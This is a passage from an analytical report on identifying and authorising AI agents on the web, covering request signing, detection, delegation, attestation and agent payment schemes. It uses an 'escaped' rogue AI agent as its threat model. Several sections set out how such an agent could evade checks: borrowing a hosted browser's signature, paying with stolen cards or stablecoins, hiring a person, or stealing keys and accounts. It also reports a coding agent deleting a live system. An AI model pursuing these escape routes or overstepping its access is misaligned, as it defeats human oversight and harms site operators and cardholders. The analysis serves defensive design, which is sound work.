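Commercial detection did much worse in Wang and colleagues' one test of it. They switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots and sent all seven agents to the site. Six completed their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which Meta owns, probably because Manus identifies itself. Cloudflare's paid service, which they did not test, may do better.

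Detectors also flag some people by mistake. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly gave a "soft block" to 7% to 15% of real traffic. At 7%, 630 of the hosting company's 9,000 human visitors would get a soft block. Even if the detector caught all ten rogue agents, that would be 63 people for every agent caught.

Even a detector that perfectly distinguished agents from people could not tell the 990 honest unsigned agents from the 10 rogue ones. If the company refused every unsigned agent, it would turn away no people, but it would turn away 99 honest agents for each rogue agent it stopped. If every honest agent signed, any unsigned visitor that the detector identified as an agent would be suspect, and the company could refuse it without losing honest customers.

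On a site that people also use, wider signing would do very little to keep rogue agents out unless the site could recognise agents pretending to be people. If all 990 honest agents began to sign, the unsigned visitors would be 9,000 people and 10 rogue agents. Rogue agents' share of unsigned visitors would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%, which would not justify refusing anyone.

### Perplexity and the agents that don't identify themselves

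Two disputes involving Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and makes the Comet browser, show that unsigned traffic is hard to deal with even when the suspected sender is a well-known company.

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new websites with robots.txt files asking all bots to stay away. When it asked Perplexity's search engine about those sites, it got detailed answers. Cloudflare reported that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared bots, more requests arrived from unlisted internet addresses, with a user agent that matched Chrome on a Mac. It estimated this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Kang and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that robots.txt does not keep AI systems out.

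Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only occasionally. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling the web to build a collection of pages.

If Perplexity had signed its requests, Cloudflare could have confirmed which ones it admitted to sending. But a company can sign some requests and send others unsigned, so the signatures couldn't have proved that the disputed traffic came from someone else.

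Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025, alleging that Comet's agent entered customers' Amazon accounts to shop while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon also alleged that Perplexity released an update to get around a technical block. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and argued that the agent has the same right to be there as the customer, because it acts for the customer with the customer's login and permission.

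In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued. She found that Amazon was likely to show that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. Neither ruling settled whether a shopping agent has to identify itself to the shop.

Comet is difficult to block because it runs on the customer's own computer. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Cloudflare stopped some requests from Perplexity's servers, but Comet completed every task. Amazon could go to court when its technical block failed because it knew which company made the agent, but it would have nobody to sue if an escaped agent used the same disguise.

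## Issuing credentials to agents

A signature lets a site link an agent's requests to a name, and the name depends on who issued the key. So far, most issuers are companies that run browsers for agents on their own servers. Most of these companies sign in their own name, regardless of who instructs the agent.

### Who signs today

ChatGPT Work's cloud browser runs on OpenAI's computers rather than the user's. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the browser signs its requests as chatgpt.com, the name Willison found in his log in 2025. The security companies Akamai and HUMAN list the traffic as ChatGPT Agent, while Cloudflare lists it in one of its menus as "dots", after OpenAI's always-on agents. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* gives a single key directory and classes the agent's access as "intermediary", which means end users can control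 it.

OpenAI's cloud browser can now do more under the name chatgpt.com than it could a few months ago. In August 2026 OpenAI told sites that the browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments. By late November it was encouraging partner sites to let the browser through their sign-in and checkout pages. A site that had decided in August to allow everything signed by chatgpt.com would have allowed the new activity without deciding again.

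Google signs some of the requests from Google-Agent under the identity agent.bot.goog, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. It advises sites to keep checking IP addresses as well, because the other requests arrive unsigned.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out a hosted browser called AgentCore Browser, which developers' agents control over the internet. If a customer turns on signing, AWS registers the signature with Cloudflare, Akamai and HUMAN, and the browser appears to sites as a verified bot, according to AWS's *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* (2025). AWS started with one signing key for the whole service and planned to give customers their own keys once the protocol was final. In October 2026, Botcrawl's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser (US East 1)* still described an identity for an AWS region, northern Virginia,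 rather than for a customer.

Amazon also checks signatures. AWS (2025) announced that its firewall, which other companies use to protect their websites, automatically allows verified agents.

Smaller browser companies differ in whose name they sign under. In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* announced that Cloudflare would recognise signatures from the hosted browsers Browserbase and Anchor Browser, among others. Kernel's *Web Bot Auth* explains that signatures from Kernel, another hosted browser, point to the customer's own key directory.

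It is unclear whether Anthropic signs its agents' requests. Fingerprint's *Bot directory*, kept by a bot-detection company, does not label any Anthropic agent as signed, but it does not label Google-Agent as signed either. specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* lists Anthropic among the companies that publish their keys. Microsoft does not appear to have announced that its assistant, Copilot, signs requests.

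Several agents, including Copilot, work on the user's own computer. Microsoft says Copilot in the Edge browser acts in the user's current window and can use the user's cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to a site. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome runs as an extension in the user's browser, according to *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)* (sshh12, 2026). Most agents of this kind seem to be unsigned, as Comet and Atlas are.

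It is hard for a provider to sign requests from an agent that runs on a user's computer. If the provider puts its signing key on the computer, the user can copy it and sign anything. The provider could keep the key on its own server and sign each request on demand, but it would then be vouching for requests from software that the user can alter. Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, may be an exception. It was designed to run locally, and it was in the first group of signed agents that Lee announced. Lee does not explain how a copy on a user's laptop would get a key.

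| Agent or browser | Name the site sees | Who may be giving the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | chatgpt.com | Any of its users |
| Google-Agent (some requests) | agent.bot.goog | Any user of the agents in Google's trial |
| AgentCore Browser (if switched on) | An Amazon identity for one region | Any AWS customer in that region, or the customer's users |
| Kernel | The customer's own key directory | That customer, or its users |
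| Cloudflare's URL Scanner | A signature used only by the scanner | Cloudflare |

Cloudflare's URL Scanner, which checks web addresses, runs on the company's hosted browser. Lee reports that the two have different signatures. A site can therefore allow the scanner, which always does the same job, and block the browser's other users, who might use it for anything.

### One bad session among a thousand

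Suppose a hosted browser signs everything with one key, and 1,000 agent sessions from it reach the hosting company in a day. In one session, the agent tests stolen card numbers at the checkout. The company wants to block that agent and keep the other 999 sessions.

The signature doesn't help distinguish the bad session's requests from others. Every request has the same Signature-Agent address and key identifier. None of the other signed fields in the request that Willison captured identifies a user or a session. The nonce changes with every request, so it can't be used to link requests from the same session.

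The company can still group requests with its own cookie and use it to end the bad session. But the agent can come back without the cookie, and its new requests look like those of any other visitor from the same platform. The company then has to either admit the agent again or block the key and lose 999 honest sessions. The company could also send the platform the time and nonce of a bad request and ask it to close the account responsible. That works only if the platform keeps the records and acts on the report.

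A narrower credential reduces the damage. Suppose the 1,000 sessions come from 50 customers, each running four agents with five sessions per agent.

| The credential identifies | Honest sessions blocked along with the bad one | What the site can do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | 999 | Set one rule for the whole platform | Any way to single out a user |
| The customer | 19 | Set rules for one company | The customer's privacy, and simple key lookup |
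| The individual agent | 4 | Give one agent more access than another | More privacy, and many more keys to manage |
| The session | 0 | Stop one task | Any memory of past behaviour |

A provider-wide key is easy for a site to use, because the site has to fetch only one directory. It also hides each user among all the others, which protects privacy but hides rogue agents just as well. The provider has a reason to police its users, since one of them can get all of them blocked.

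With customer keys, site operators can write rules for companies they know. AWS gives the example of a financial company, FinCo, whose agents log in to its suppliers' websites. A supplier could allow FinCo's agents 100 requests a minute, forbid them to create accounts, and block all other signed agents. FinCo loses some privacy, because the operator of every site its agents visit can see that FinCo is interested. A supplier that recognises a rich customer could also charge it more.

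Giving customers their own keys also means that sites have far more keys to find. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposes registries, which are plain lists of key directory addresses that anybody can publish and any site can import. An operator can add a card to its directory giving a contact address, the agent's purpose and the number of requests to expect. The operator writes the card, so a site has to trust that whoever compiled the list checked it.

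A request can also name the platform and the customer together. Meunier and Major allow several signatures on one request, and their August 2026 draft gives the example of an agent using a remote browser. The agent signs part of the request, then the browser adds a signature that also covers the agent's. The hosting company could then block the agent and continue to serve the browser's other customers. The second signature shows only that the first was present, not that the browser company approved of the request or that anyone permitted the agent to make it.

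An individual agent is harder to define. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes an agent as a configuration consisting of a model, written instructions, a set of tools and some credentials. Its owner can change any of these, and the same configuration can run as thousands of copies at once. Many companies do not yet distinguish between their agents, even internally. In a survey the paper cites, 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

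An agent key becomes a personal key if the customer is one person with one agent. Meunier and Major rule out personal keys because of the tracking risk, but they also advise against sharing one key across unrelated agents. A provider that serves millions of individuals has few ways to issue keys that follow both recommendations.

A session credential avoids most tracking because it expires when the task is done. Blocking it therefore doesn't affect the next session, which has a new credential and no history. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, a code for the account behind a shared agent, is a compromise between limiting tracking and making blocks last.

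As with session credentials, blocking a customer or agent key achieves little if somebody can replace it in seconds. The issuer has to limit how many keys an account can have and how easily somebody can open another account.

### Showing whom an agent acts for

Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation, in which a person or company gives an agent permission to act for them. Several other proposals cover it, or at least try to give agents identities that last longer than a single request.

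In an early proposal, IDs for AI systems, Chan and co-authors suggested giving agents visible identifiers that mark what they produce. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) object in *VET Your Agent* that these identifiers are voluntary and come with no security guarantees. A rogue agent could leave its identifier off.

South and co-authors proposed authenticated delegation, in which a user gives an agent a credential that binds the agent to the user and lets it act on their behalf across different services. Grigor and colleagues point out that the credential does not prove that the agent produced a given action, because the company whose computers run the agent could have forged the action.

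The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, took up delegation in its 2025 paper on agent identity. Its approach builds on OAuth, the system behind most "allow this app to use your account" buttons. With OAuth as it stands, an agent often ends up using the person's own token, and the site cannot tell the two apart. Otsuka and colleagues describe how an exchange of tokens would fix this. Suppose a manager at the bookkeeping firm wants an agent to order a server:

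1. The manager logs in, and the login server issues a token in the manager's name.
2. The agent sends the login server this token together with a credential of its own.
3. The login server issues a new token with two separate entries, one for the manager and one for the agent.
4. The hosting company reads both entries and knows that the manager's agent, not the manager, placed the order.

If the agent needs permission hours later, when the manager has left the desk, the login server can send a prompt to the manager's phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt this will work for agents in general, because agents act far faster than people can approve their actions.

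The exchange handles one step of delegation. Agents also pass work to other agents, and each step should narrow the permission and never widen it. If the manager allows one server a month, the agent may ask a purchasing agent for one server but not fifty. The hosting company would have to check the whole chain back to the manager. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for this in April 2026, and sites have no shared vocabulary for deciding whether one permission is narrower than another.

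The US standards agency NIST has mostly been defining the problem. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on agent identity that covers five areas: authentication, authorisation, proof of who did what, defence against prompt injection, and governance. Otsuka and colleagues say the paper gives no guidance on how to implement any of them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on agent standards in the same month.

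Companies do use parts of this. OAuth is widely used, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, supports a recent version of it. But once an agent has connected to one of the protocol's servers, it can use every tool there without a further check, even if the permission it received at login was narrow.

### Tying a key to the software

A credential can also depend on which software is running. Checking this is called attestation, and large companies already use it inside their own systems. The best-established method is SPIFFE, a standard for giving short-lived certificates to running programs.

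Otsuka and colleagues describe a small supervising program that runs on each server. When the bookkeeping firm's agent starts and requests a certificate, the supervisor checks details such as which user account started it and whether the fingerprint of its software package matches the registered one. The agent gets a certificate only if everything matches, so another program on the same server can't obtain that certificate just by requesting it. Block runs a full version of this system in production.

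Such a certificate would help against an intruder that breaks into the firm's server and starts its own agent there, because the intruder's software would fail the check. It would help the hosting company less, because the company has no reason to trust the firm's supervisor, which the firm could have set up to approve anything. An IETF draft called AIMS would extend the approach to agents and link each agent's certificate to its owner. The draft's security section was still a placeholder ("TODO Security") when Otsuka and colleagues examined it.

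Grigor and colleagues designed a system called VET for cases where nobody trusts the company running the agent. They report that some developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and that others allegedly manipulated their agents' outputs to advertise cryptocurrencies. VET starts with a document that specifies the agent's configuration and how to check each part of it. The agent then supplies proofs with its output. For example, if the agent gets its reasoning from a model provider over the internet, the proof can be a notarised record of the encrypted exchange. A verifier can then confirm that the answer came from that provider and that nobody changed it on the way.

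A model call with one of these proofs usually took less than three times as long as a call without one. For public data, such as a price feed, a method that needs less computation and relies on tamper-resistant hardware was often enough. Grigor and colleagues also built a trading agent that proved each of its decisions. No website or hosting company appears to require such proofs from visiting agents.

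VET has two gaps relevant to rogue agents. It assumes that the model provider behaves as described, and it cannot stop a dishonest host from delaying or suppressing answers the host dislikes. For example, a host could run an honest agent many times and publish only the outputs it prefers, each with a valid proof.

Otsuka and colleagues describe another proposal, which would put a fingerprint of the model's weights into the agent's identity document so that any change to the model would invalidate the identity. This ties the credential more closely to the agent than anything in Web Bot Auth, because a site would learn which model it is dealing with.

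### Why a credential can't vouch for intentions

If all these proposals worked, the hosting company would know the agent's owner, the person it acts for, its exact software and its exact model. The AWS coding agent that deleted a live system in December 2025 would probably have passed all of these checks. It was the right agent, on the right computers, with valid access and a real assignment. But it made a bad decision about how to fix a bug, after any login check would have finished.

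Otsuka and colleagues argue that existing methods authenticate an agent's components but not its behavior. A model can respond differently to the same input, and text it reads during a task can change what it tries to do. Neither alters the key, the software package or the weights, so the credential stays valid.

A model's weights determine its tendencies, and testers can measure those. If a credential identified the model, a site could look up its test results and refuse a version with a bad record. If tests show that a version misbehaves in one session out of 10,000, the hosting company can use that figure to decide whether to accept the version. But it can't tell which session will be the bad one, because the credential is identical in all of them. The figure may also be too low if an attacker is choosing what the agent reads.

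A credential can bind a key to an operator, a user, a program or a set of weights. Each of these helps people recognise an agent or trace it later, but none of them binds the key to what the model is trying to do.

### Models that anyone can download

OpenAI can sign ChatGPT's requests because it runs both the model and the cloud browser. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can't do this because other people run the model on their own computers and the developer never sees the requests. The developer could include a signing key with the download, but then anyone could use the key, and a signature wouldn't show who sent a request.

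A fingerprint of the weights would not distinguish an honest company's agent from an escaped agent running the same weights. Otsuka and colleagues note that two copies of the same weights have the same identity as models. If sites banned a fingerprint, they would block the honest users too, and a rogue agent could get a new fingerprint by changing a few of the weights.

A site that accepted only agents signed by the company that made their model would turn away every business that runs an open-weight model on its own servers. Those businesses would need credentials from another source. A hosted browser can supply them because its signature doesn't depend on the model. In AWS's published sample code, the developer chooses the browser and the model separately. The model is Anthropic's, and the signature identifies Amazon's browser.

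An escaped agent that runs on downloaded weights could use the same route. If it had an account with a hosted browser that signs requests for its customers, its requests would carry the browser company's signature, which many sites accept. AWS reports that a growing number of sites protected by Cloudflare, HUMAN and Akamai allow verified bots by default. At those sites, the agent would face fewer obstacles with the signature than without it. The browser company could stop it by closing the account, but would first have to notice that the customer was an escaped agent.

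## Authorising an agent to pay

An escaped agent that used a hosted browser's signature to reach the hosting company's order page would still have to pay for the server. Visa, Mastercard and Google have designed payment schemes for agents. These schemes can check whether the agent is enrolled with a card network, whether a user consented to the purchase, and whether the order matches what the user agreed to.

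### One purchase, from consent to approval

Suppose the manager at the bookkeeping firm wants a server today for at most $200, but will be in meetings when the agent finds one. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers this case. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms, including Mastercard and American Express, supported it when it launched in 2025. Google has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance and added support for purchases made while the user is away, according to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

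AP2 relies on mandates, the signed records of what a user authorised. An open mandate sets limits, and a closed mandate applies to one particular order. Based on the flow in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts the limits: one server, from this hosting company, for no more than $200, today. A confirmation screen shows them to the manager, who approves with a fingerprint. The software behind the screen signs two open mandates, one for the order and one for the payment. Both contain the agent's public key.
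2. The agent picks a server that costs $180. The hosting company signs a record of the order and its price.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates containing a fingerprint of that record, so nobody can attach them to a different order.
4. The firm's digital wallet, which holds its card details, checks the signatures on the payment mandates and compares the payment with the manager's limits. It then supplies a payment token, which it may get from the card network.
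5. The hosting company checks that the order mandates match its own record, and that the manager allowed this seller and this item.
6. The hosting company's payment processor checks that the token is for this order, then sends the payment to the bank that issued the card.
7. The bank approves or declines the payment. It can also ask the manager to confirm it, for example in a banking app.

If the hosting company can't tell whether the order meets the limits, it can ask for the manager to come back and approve the exact order.

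AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to do all the checking and bars language models from the confirmation screen, because its designers treat any language model as a possible attacker. To protect privacy, order mandates go to the hosting company, while payment mandates go to the wallet, the network and the processor. In a dispute, a fingerprint shared by the two kinds of mandate lets somebody match them.

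### How Visa's protocol identifies the agent

AP2 leaves merchants to decide which agents to deal with. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps them decide by adding stricter rules to Web Bot Auth.

Web Bot Auth lets any agent publish its own key. Under Visa's protocol, agents must register with Visa, and sites look up the agents' keys in a directory Visa hosts. Lohe and Allen describe the same arrangement for Mastercard. A key that an escaped agent made for itself would fail the lookup, so the agent would have to get through the network's enrolment checks or steal a registered key.

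Each signature also has a tag, which is "agent-browser-auth" when the agent is browsing a shop and "agent-payer-auth" when it is paying. A merchant could use the tag to let registered agents read its prices but refuse their payments. The agent chooses the tag itself, so the payment tag is not evidence that a user agreed to anything.

Cloudflare can check the signature on the merchant's behalf. It follows the usual steps for Web Bot Auth, and also rejects a signature if it has seen the nonce recently or if the tag isn't one of these two. In Lohe and Allen's sample request, the signature lasts an hour and covers the site name and the page. The sample has the general Web Bot Auth tag, so it would fail the tag check they describe.

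That signature doesn't cover the body of the request, which would hold the card details. Visa therefore has the agent put a second signed object, called a payment container, in the body. This object uses the same key and nonce as the request. If the agent pays by filling in a form, the container includes a fingerprint of the card number, expiry date and security code the agent meant to enter.

Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a merchant guide to both networks, explains how to use the container. The merchant compares the two nonces, fetches the key and verifies the container's signature. It then calculates a fingerprint of the card details from the form. If a malicious script on the page has swapped in another card, the fingerprints differ and the merchant should decline the payment.

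The agent can also send the merchant a signed identity token, issued by Visa, that identifies the customer the agent represents. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), a merchant needs to know whether the agent is legitimate, whether it acts for a specific user, and whether it has valid instructions to buy. The registered key helps show that the agent is legitimate, and the identity token helps show that it acts for a specific user. The agent's signature is weaker evidence of valid instructions, because a hijacked agent could sign an order that its user never wanted.

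Under Mastercard's guide, the merchant makes the final decision whenever a check fails. If it can't find the agent's key, or the key has expired, it may reject the payment or just look harder for fraud. Merchants following the guide also skip the nonce comparison if a payment container arrives without a signature on the request. Someone who had copied a container could therefore avoid the comparison by leaving off the signature, although the payment would still need a token that the network accepts.

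### Mastercard's Agentic Tokens

Mastercard (2025) announced Agent Pay in April 2025, with a new kind of payment token called an Agentic Token. Agentic Tokens build on the tokens that already replace card numbers in contactless phone payments. Agents must register before they can pay, customers set rules for what an agent may buy, and banks and merchants can see that an agent made the payment.

A bank that knows an agent is paying can apply different fraud rules. Mastercard's guide says that an agent that logs in to a customer's account at a shop may not pay with the card saved there, because the bank could not tell that an agent was paying. But a shop can enforce this rule only against agents it recognises. If a rogue agent logged in with a stolen password and sent no signature, the shop would probably offer it the saved card, as it would any customer.

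Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* describes a version of the token that fits the ordinary card fields on a checkout page. A proxy checks the agent's signature and the agent types the token into the form, so the shop doesn't have to write any new code. The same form still accepts ordinary card numbers.

American Express launched a developer kit for agent payments in April 2026. Its cardholders link their cards to specific agents in the company's app, where they can also review the agents' upcoming purchases.

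### What the user signed

Enrolment with a card network doesn't show that the manager wanted a server. Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to provide that evidence. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. It works alongside AP2 and other payment protocols.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) sets out a chain of signed documents. Each one names the key that must sign the next.

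| Document | Who signs it | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company that provides the payment credential | The user's email address, the last four digits of the card, and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| Limits | The user's device | What the agent may buy, and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Purchase | The agent | The final order and payment | About five minutes |

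If the manager is there to approve the final order, the manager's device signs the exact order and price, and the agent doesn't sign anything. The approval lasts about 15 minutes.

The five-minute lifetime stops anyone from reusing an old purchase document. It gives little protection against a thief who has both the agent's key and the document setting the limits, because the thief can sign new purchases until the limits expire, perhaps a month later.

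The limits cover only part of what a user might want. Software can enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant, but Mastercard treats a product's name, brand, colour and size as background information. If the manager had asked for a fast server and the agent bought a slow one for $180, the purchase could pass. AP2 also lets the manager list acceptable product codes and quantities, which would rule out both the slow server and an order for fifty. This works only if the manager knows the codes in advance or checks the ones the agent suggests.

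A merchant also has to decide whether to believe that a person approved the limits. Under AP2, an outside issuer, such as a bank, can vouch for the confirmation screen. The agent's provider can instead run the screen and sign the mandates with its own key, but then the merchant has only the provider's word that anyone saw them. AP2 requires the provider to keep that key away from the agent. An agent that obtained the key could forge consent for any customer whose card it could use.

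The documentation could also cause an expensive mistake. AP2 expresses the limit on a single purchase in cents, so the 20000 in the sample mandate means $200. But another example of the same limit gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If a wallet's software read 20000 as dollars, it would approve a purchase of up to $20,000.

### Shared payment tokens, and what is in use

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced a simpler approach, Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, on 29 September 2025. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* describes it as the first live use of the two companies' Agentic Commerce Protocol. The shopper confirms an order in ChatGPT, and Stripe issues a Shared Payment Token that lets one seller charge up to a set amount before the token expires. The seller never receives the card number. A rogue agent could not request such a token from outside,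 but it might get one by taking over a shopper's account.

Nobody appears to have published figures for how many payments agents make through any of these schemes. What is known suggests that most of them were still small in 2026:

- Visa has published its protocol and sample code. Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agent Payments Protocol* reported in June 2026 that Visa had connected its agent payments to ChatGPT.
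- Mastercard's Agent Pay has handled a payment on the Spanish bank Santander's live systems. KYE Protocol's *Agent purchasing* notes that both companies called it a pilot and not a commercial launch.
- Verifiable Intent is a draft, version 0.1. Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay.
- AP2 was in early pilots on 28 July 2026, and Lumar (2026), which tracks such standards, had found no verified use of it in live commerce outside Google.

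AP2's documentation still says that users will hand whole purchases over to agents in "the near future". A merchant that accepted only agent tokens today would turn away nearly all its customers.

### How much a thief could take

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent has a token that lets only this agent spend up to $200 in total at one hosting company within one day. The firm's card has $5,000 of available credit. These figures are illustrative, and the table assumes that nobody notices the theft in time.

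| What the thief has | Where it works | Most the thief could take |
|---|---|---|
| The card number and security code | Any shop that accepts them | $5,000 |
| An unrestricted token for the same card | Any shop that accepts it | $5,000 |
| The limited token, without the agent's key | Nowhere, if everyone checks the key | $0 |
| The limited token and the agent's key | One hosting company, for one day | $200 |
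| The same, after the agent has bought its $180 server | One hosting company, for the rest of the day | $20 |

The limited token reduces the maximum loss from $5,000 to $200, and a thief would have to steal its key as well to use it. An unrestricted token has the same maximum loss as the card, though the bank can cancel the token without replacing the card.

The merchant limit also restricts what a thief can buy. A thief with a stolen card number could buy gift cards or phones and resell them, but one with this token can only rent servers from one company, which can shut the servers down once the firm complains.

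The $200 maximum limits total spending only if someone tracks the payments. The sample mandate in AP2's documentation, like this token, lasts an hour and allows up to $200 at one merchant, but its $200 limit applies to each payment. To stop a second payment, AP2 relies mainly on code in the shopping agent, which must not sign another order until it has a receipt showing that the previous one failed. A thief with the agent's key would not run that code. Wallets and networks may reject the extra orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If they let ten orders through, the thief could take $2,000. AP2 also has an optional budget limit, but whoever checks it must keep a running total.

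A limit on each token does not protect a company that stores thousands of them. If a thief stole the tokens and keys of 10,000 customers, each with a $200 limit, the maximum loss would be $2 million.

For the escaped agent, $200 might be plenty, because it would pay for the month on one server that the agent wanted.

### Which check a rogue agent would fail

The results below assume that the merchant, the wallet and the network make all three checks and refuse any payment that fails.

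| Agent | Is it enrolled? | Did a user consent? | Does the order match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaped agent with no stolen credentials | No | No | There is nothing to match |
| Escaped agent with the firm's mandate and agent key | Yes, as the firm's agent | Yes, but for the firm's purchase | Yes, if it stays within the limits |
| The firm's agent, after a hijacking | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the attacker stays within the limits |
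| The firm's agent, ordering fifty servers by mistake | Yes | Yes | No |
| A criminal's agent, using the criminal's own card | Yes, if its provider is enrolled | Yes | Yes |

An escaped agent with nothing but its own key fails the enrolment check and can't show consent, which is a real obstacle.

Once an agent has valid credentials, only the check that the order matches the manager's consent can still stop it. This check is good at catching large mistakes, such as an order for fifty servers when the manager allowed one, but much worse at catching misuse within the limits. The manager agreed to one server from this company for up to $200. If a hijacked agent buys one for $180 and gives the attacker the password, every signature is genuine and the order matches what the manager agreed to.

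Tighter limits would catch more of these cases but leave the agent less to decide. If the manager approves the exact server, price and account, a hijacked agent can't substitute another order, but the manager has to do most of the shopping.

The criminal's agent passes because these schemes don't check why somebody wants a server. The hosting company would at least know which customer was responsible, if the criminal used their own identity.

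### Paying some other way

The escaped agent could avoid agent payment schemes by entering an ordinary card number, paying in cryptocurrency or getting a person to pay.

Ordinary card entry needs the least preparation. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce* tells merchants that agents use their sites as people do, filling in forms and going through the standard checkout. An agent with a stolen card number can do the same without a cryptographic signature. It looks like a person using a card to the merchant, and the payment looks like an ordinary online purchase to the bank. Both still run their usual fraud checks, and the bank may ask the cardholder to confirm. If the bank doesn't ask, the payment can go through without anyone checking for enrolment or a mandate.

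AP2 has a similar weakness. A merchant that doesn't support mandates can reply with an error, which the agent may take as a signal to use the ordinary checkout. An honest agent might then ask its user to finish the purchase, but a rogue agent could enter a stolen card number.

Stablecoins avoid the card networks altogether. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency that is meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed x402 so that programs could pay with stablecoins over the web. The name comes from 402, a web error code that means "payment required". Suppose a hosting company accepts it:

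1. The agent asks for a server.
2. The company replies with code 402, a price and the address of its wallet.
3. The agent signs a transfer of that amount with the key to its own wallet and sends the request again.
4. The company, or a service it uses, checks the signature and the agent's balance, then completes the transfer on a blockchain.
5. The company provides the server.

The signed transfer has a fixed amount, recipient and expiry time, so it is about as limited as a good payment token. But it identifies the payer only by a wallet, which anyone can create. The escaped agent would pass every check in the list if it had enough stablecoins. Lohe and Allen write that Cloudflare added x402 to its developer tools so that anyone building an agent could use it.

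The agent would still have to earn or steal the stablecoins and find a willing seller. A hosting company can require proof of identity however a customer pays. AP2's sample code shows how to combine mandates with x402, and Visa said in 2025 that it was working with Coinbase to make its own protocol compatible with x402. A seller could then ask stablecoin customers for proof of enrolment or consent. But x402 works without these proofs, and sellers who want the business have little reason to require them.

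Card payments are also entering this market. In March 2026, Visa (2026) published a way to use cards with the Machine Payments Protocol, a system from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo. It lets agents buy computing power and cloud services without visiting a checkout page. If hosting companies came to prefer enrolled agents with cards over agents with anonymous wallets, the escaped agent would have fewer sellers to choose from.

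The agent's remaining option is to pay a person online to rent the server and hand over the password. That person can use their own card in an ordinary browser, where no agent checks apply, or ask an enrolled agent to place the order, which passes all three checks because a real customer consented to it. A $50 fee on a $200 server would raise the agent's cost by a quarter. The agent would also have to trust the person not to keep the money or report the agent, and investigators would have someone to question.

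### Making agent tokens the only way to pay

Banks would have to stop accepting card numbers alone for online payments and require either an agent token or fresh proof that the cardholder had approved the payment. They can already get this proof through 3-D Secure, a system in which the bank asks the cardholder to confirm a payment, often in an app. European rules require this kind of authentication for many online payments.

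Merchants dislike the extra step because some customers give up. In the earlier example, the hosting company had 900 human buyers a week. If a confirmation step put off 3% of them (also an illustrative figure), the company would lose 27 orders a week and would most likely stop far fewer rogue agents than that. Banks would also need another arrangement for subscriptions and saved cards, because the customer often isn't present to confirm the payment.

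Alternatively, merchants could accept ordinary cards from people and only tokens from agents. People could keep paying as they do now, but merchants would have to recognise agents pretending to be people. Nobody has shown that current detectors can do this reliably.

To close the stablecoin route, every company that rents out servers would have to refuse payment from a wallet unless it knew who owned the wallet. The escaped agent would need only one company that accepted anonymous payment, although that company might charge more or have few servers to rent.

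Even if banks and sellers did all of this, an agent could hire a person to approve the payment on their own phone. This would look to the bank like a genuine customer renting a server.

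## Protecting signing keys and tokens from theft

An escaped agent with no credentials of its own can try to steal someone else's. A site or payment network usually can't tell when a thief is using a valid credential, so its checks depend on how well the owners protect their keys and tokens.

### What a thief can take

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent signs its own requests, uses a bearer token to reach its model provider, and has an account with a hosted browser that signs requests for its customers. A thief could target the agent's signing key, the token, or the browser account.

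A thief who has a copy of a firm's signing key can sign as that firm from any computer. If the key belonged to a large provider, the thief could pass for any of that provider's users.

A stolen bearer token works only at the service that issued it, but it is easier to use than a stolen signing key because the thief doesn't have to sign anything.

The thief logs in to the firm's account on the hosted browser with the firm's password or a copied login cookie, and tells the browser to order a server. The browser company's software signs the order as it would for any customer, so the hosting company receives a genuine signature. Better protection for the signing key would make no difference, because the key never left the browser company. The same would happen if someone took over a ChatGPT account and sent its agent to the hosting company's website.

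| What the thief has | Where it works | Name the site sees | What ends the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's signing key | Every site that trusts the firm's keys | The firm | Sites stop accepting the key |
| The firm's bearer token | The service that issued it | The firm | The token expires or the service cancels it |
| The firm's hosted-browser account | Every site that accepts the browser's signatures | The browser company | The firm or the browser company locks the thief out |

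### Credentials left in the open

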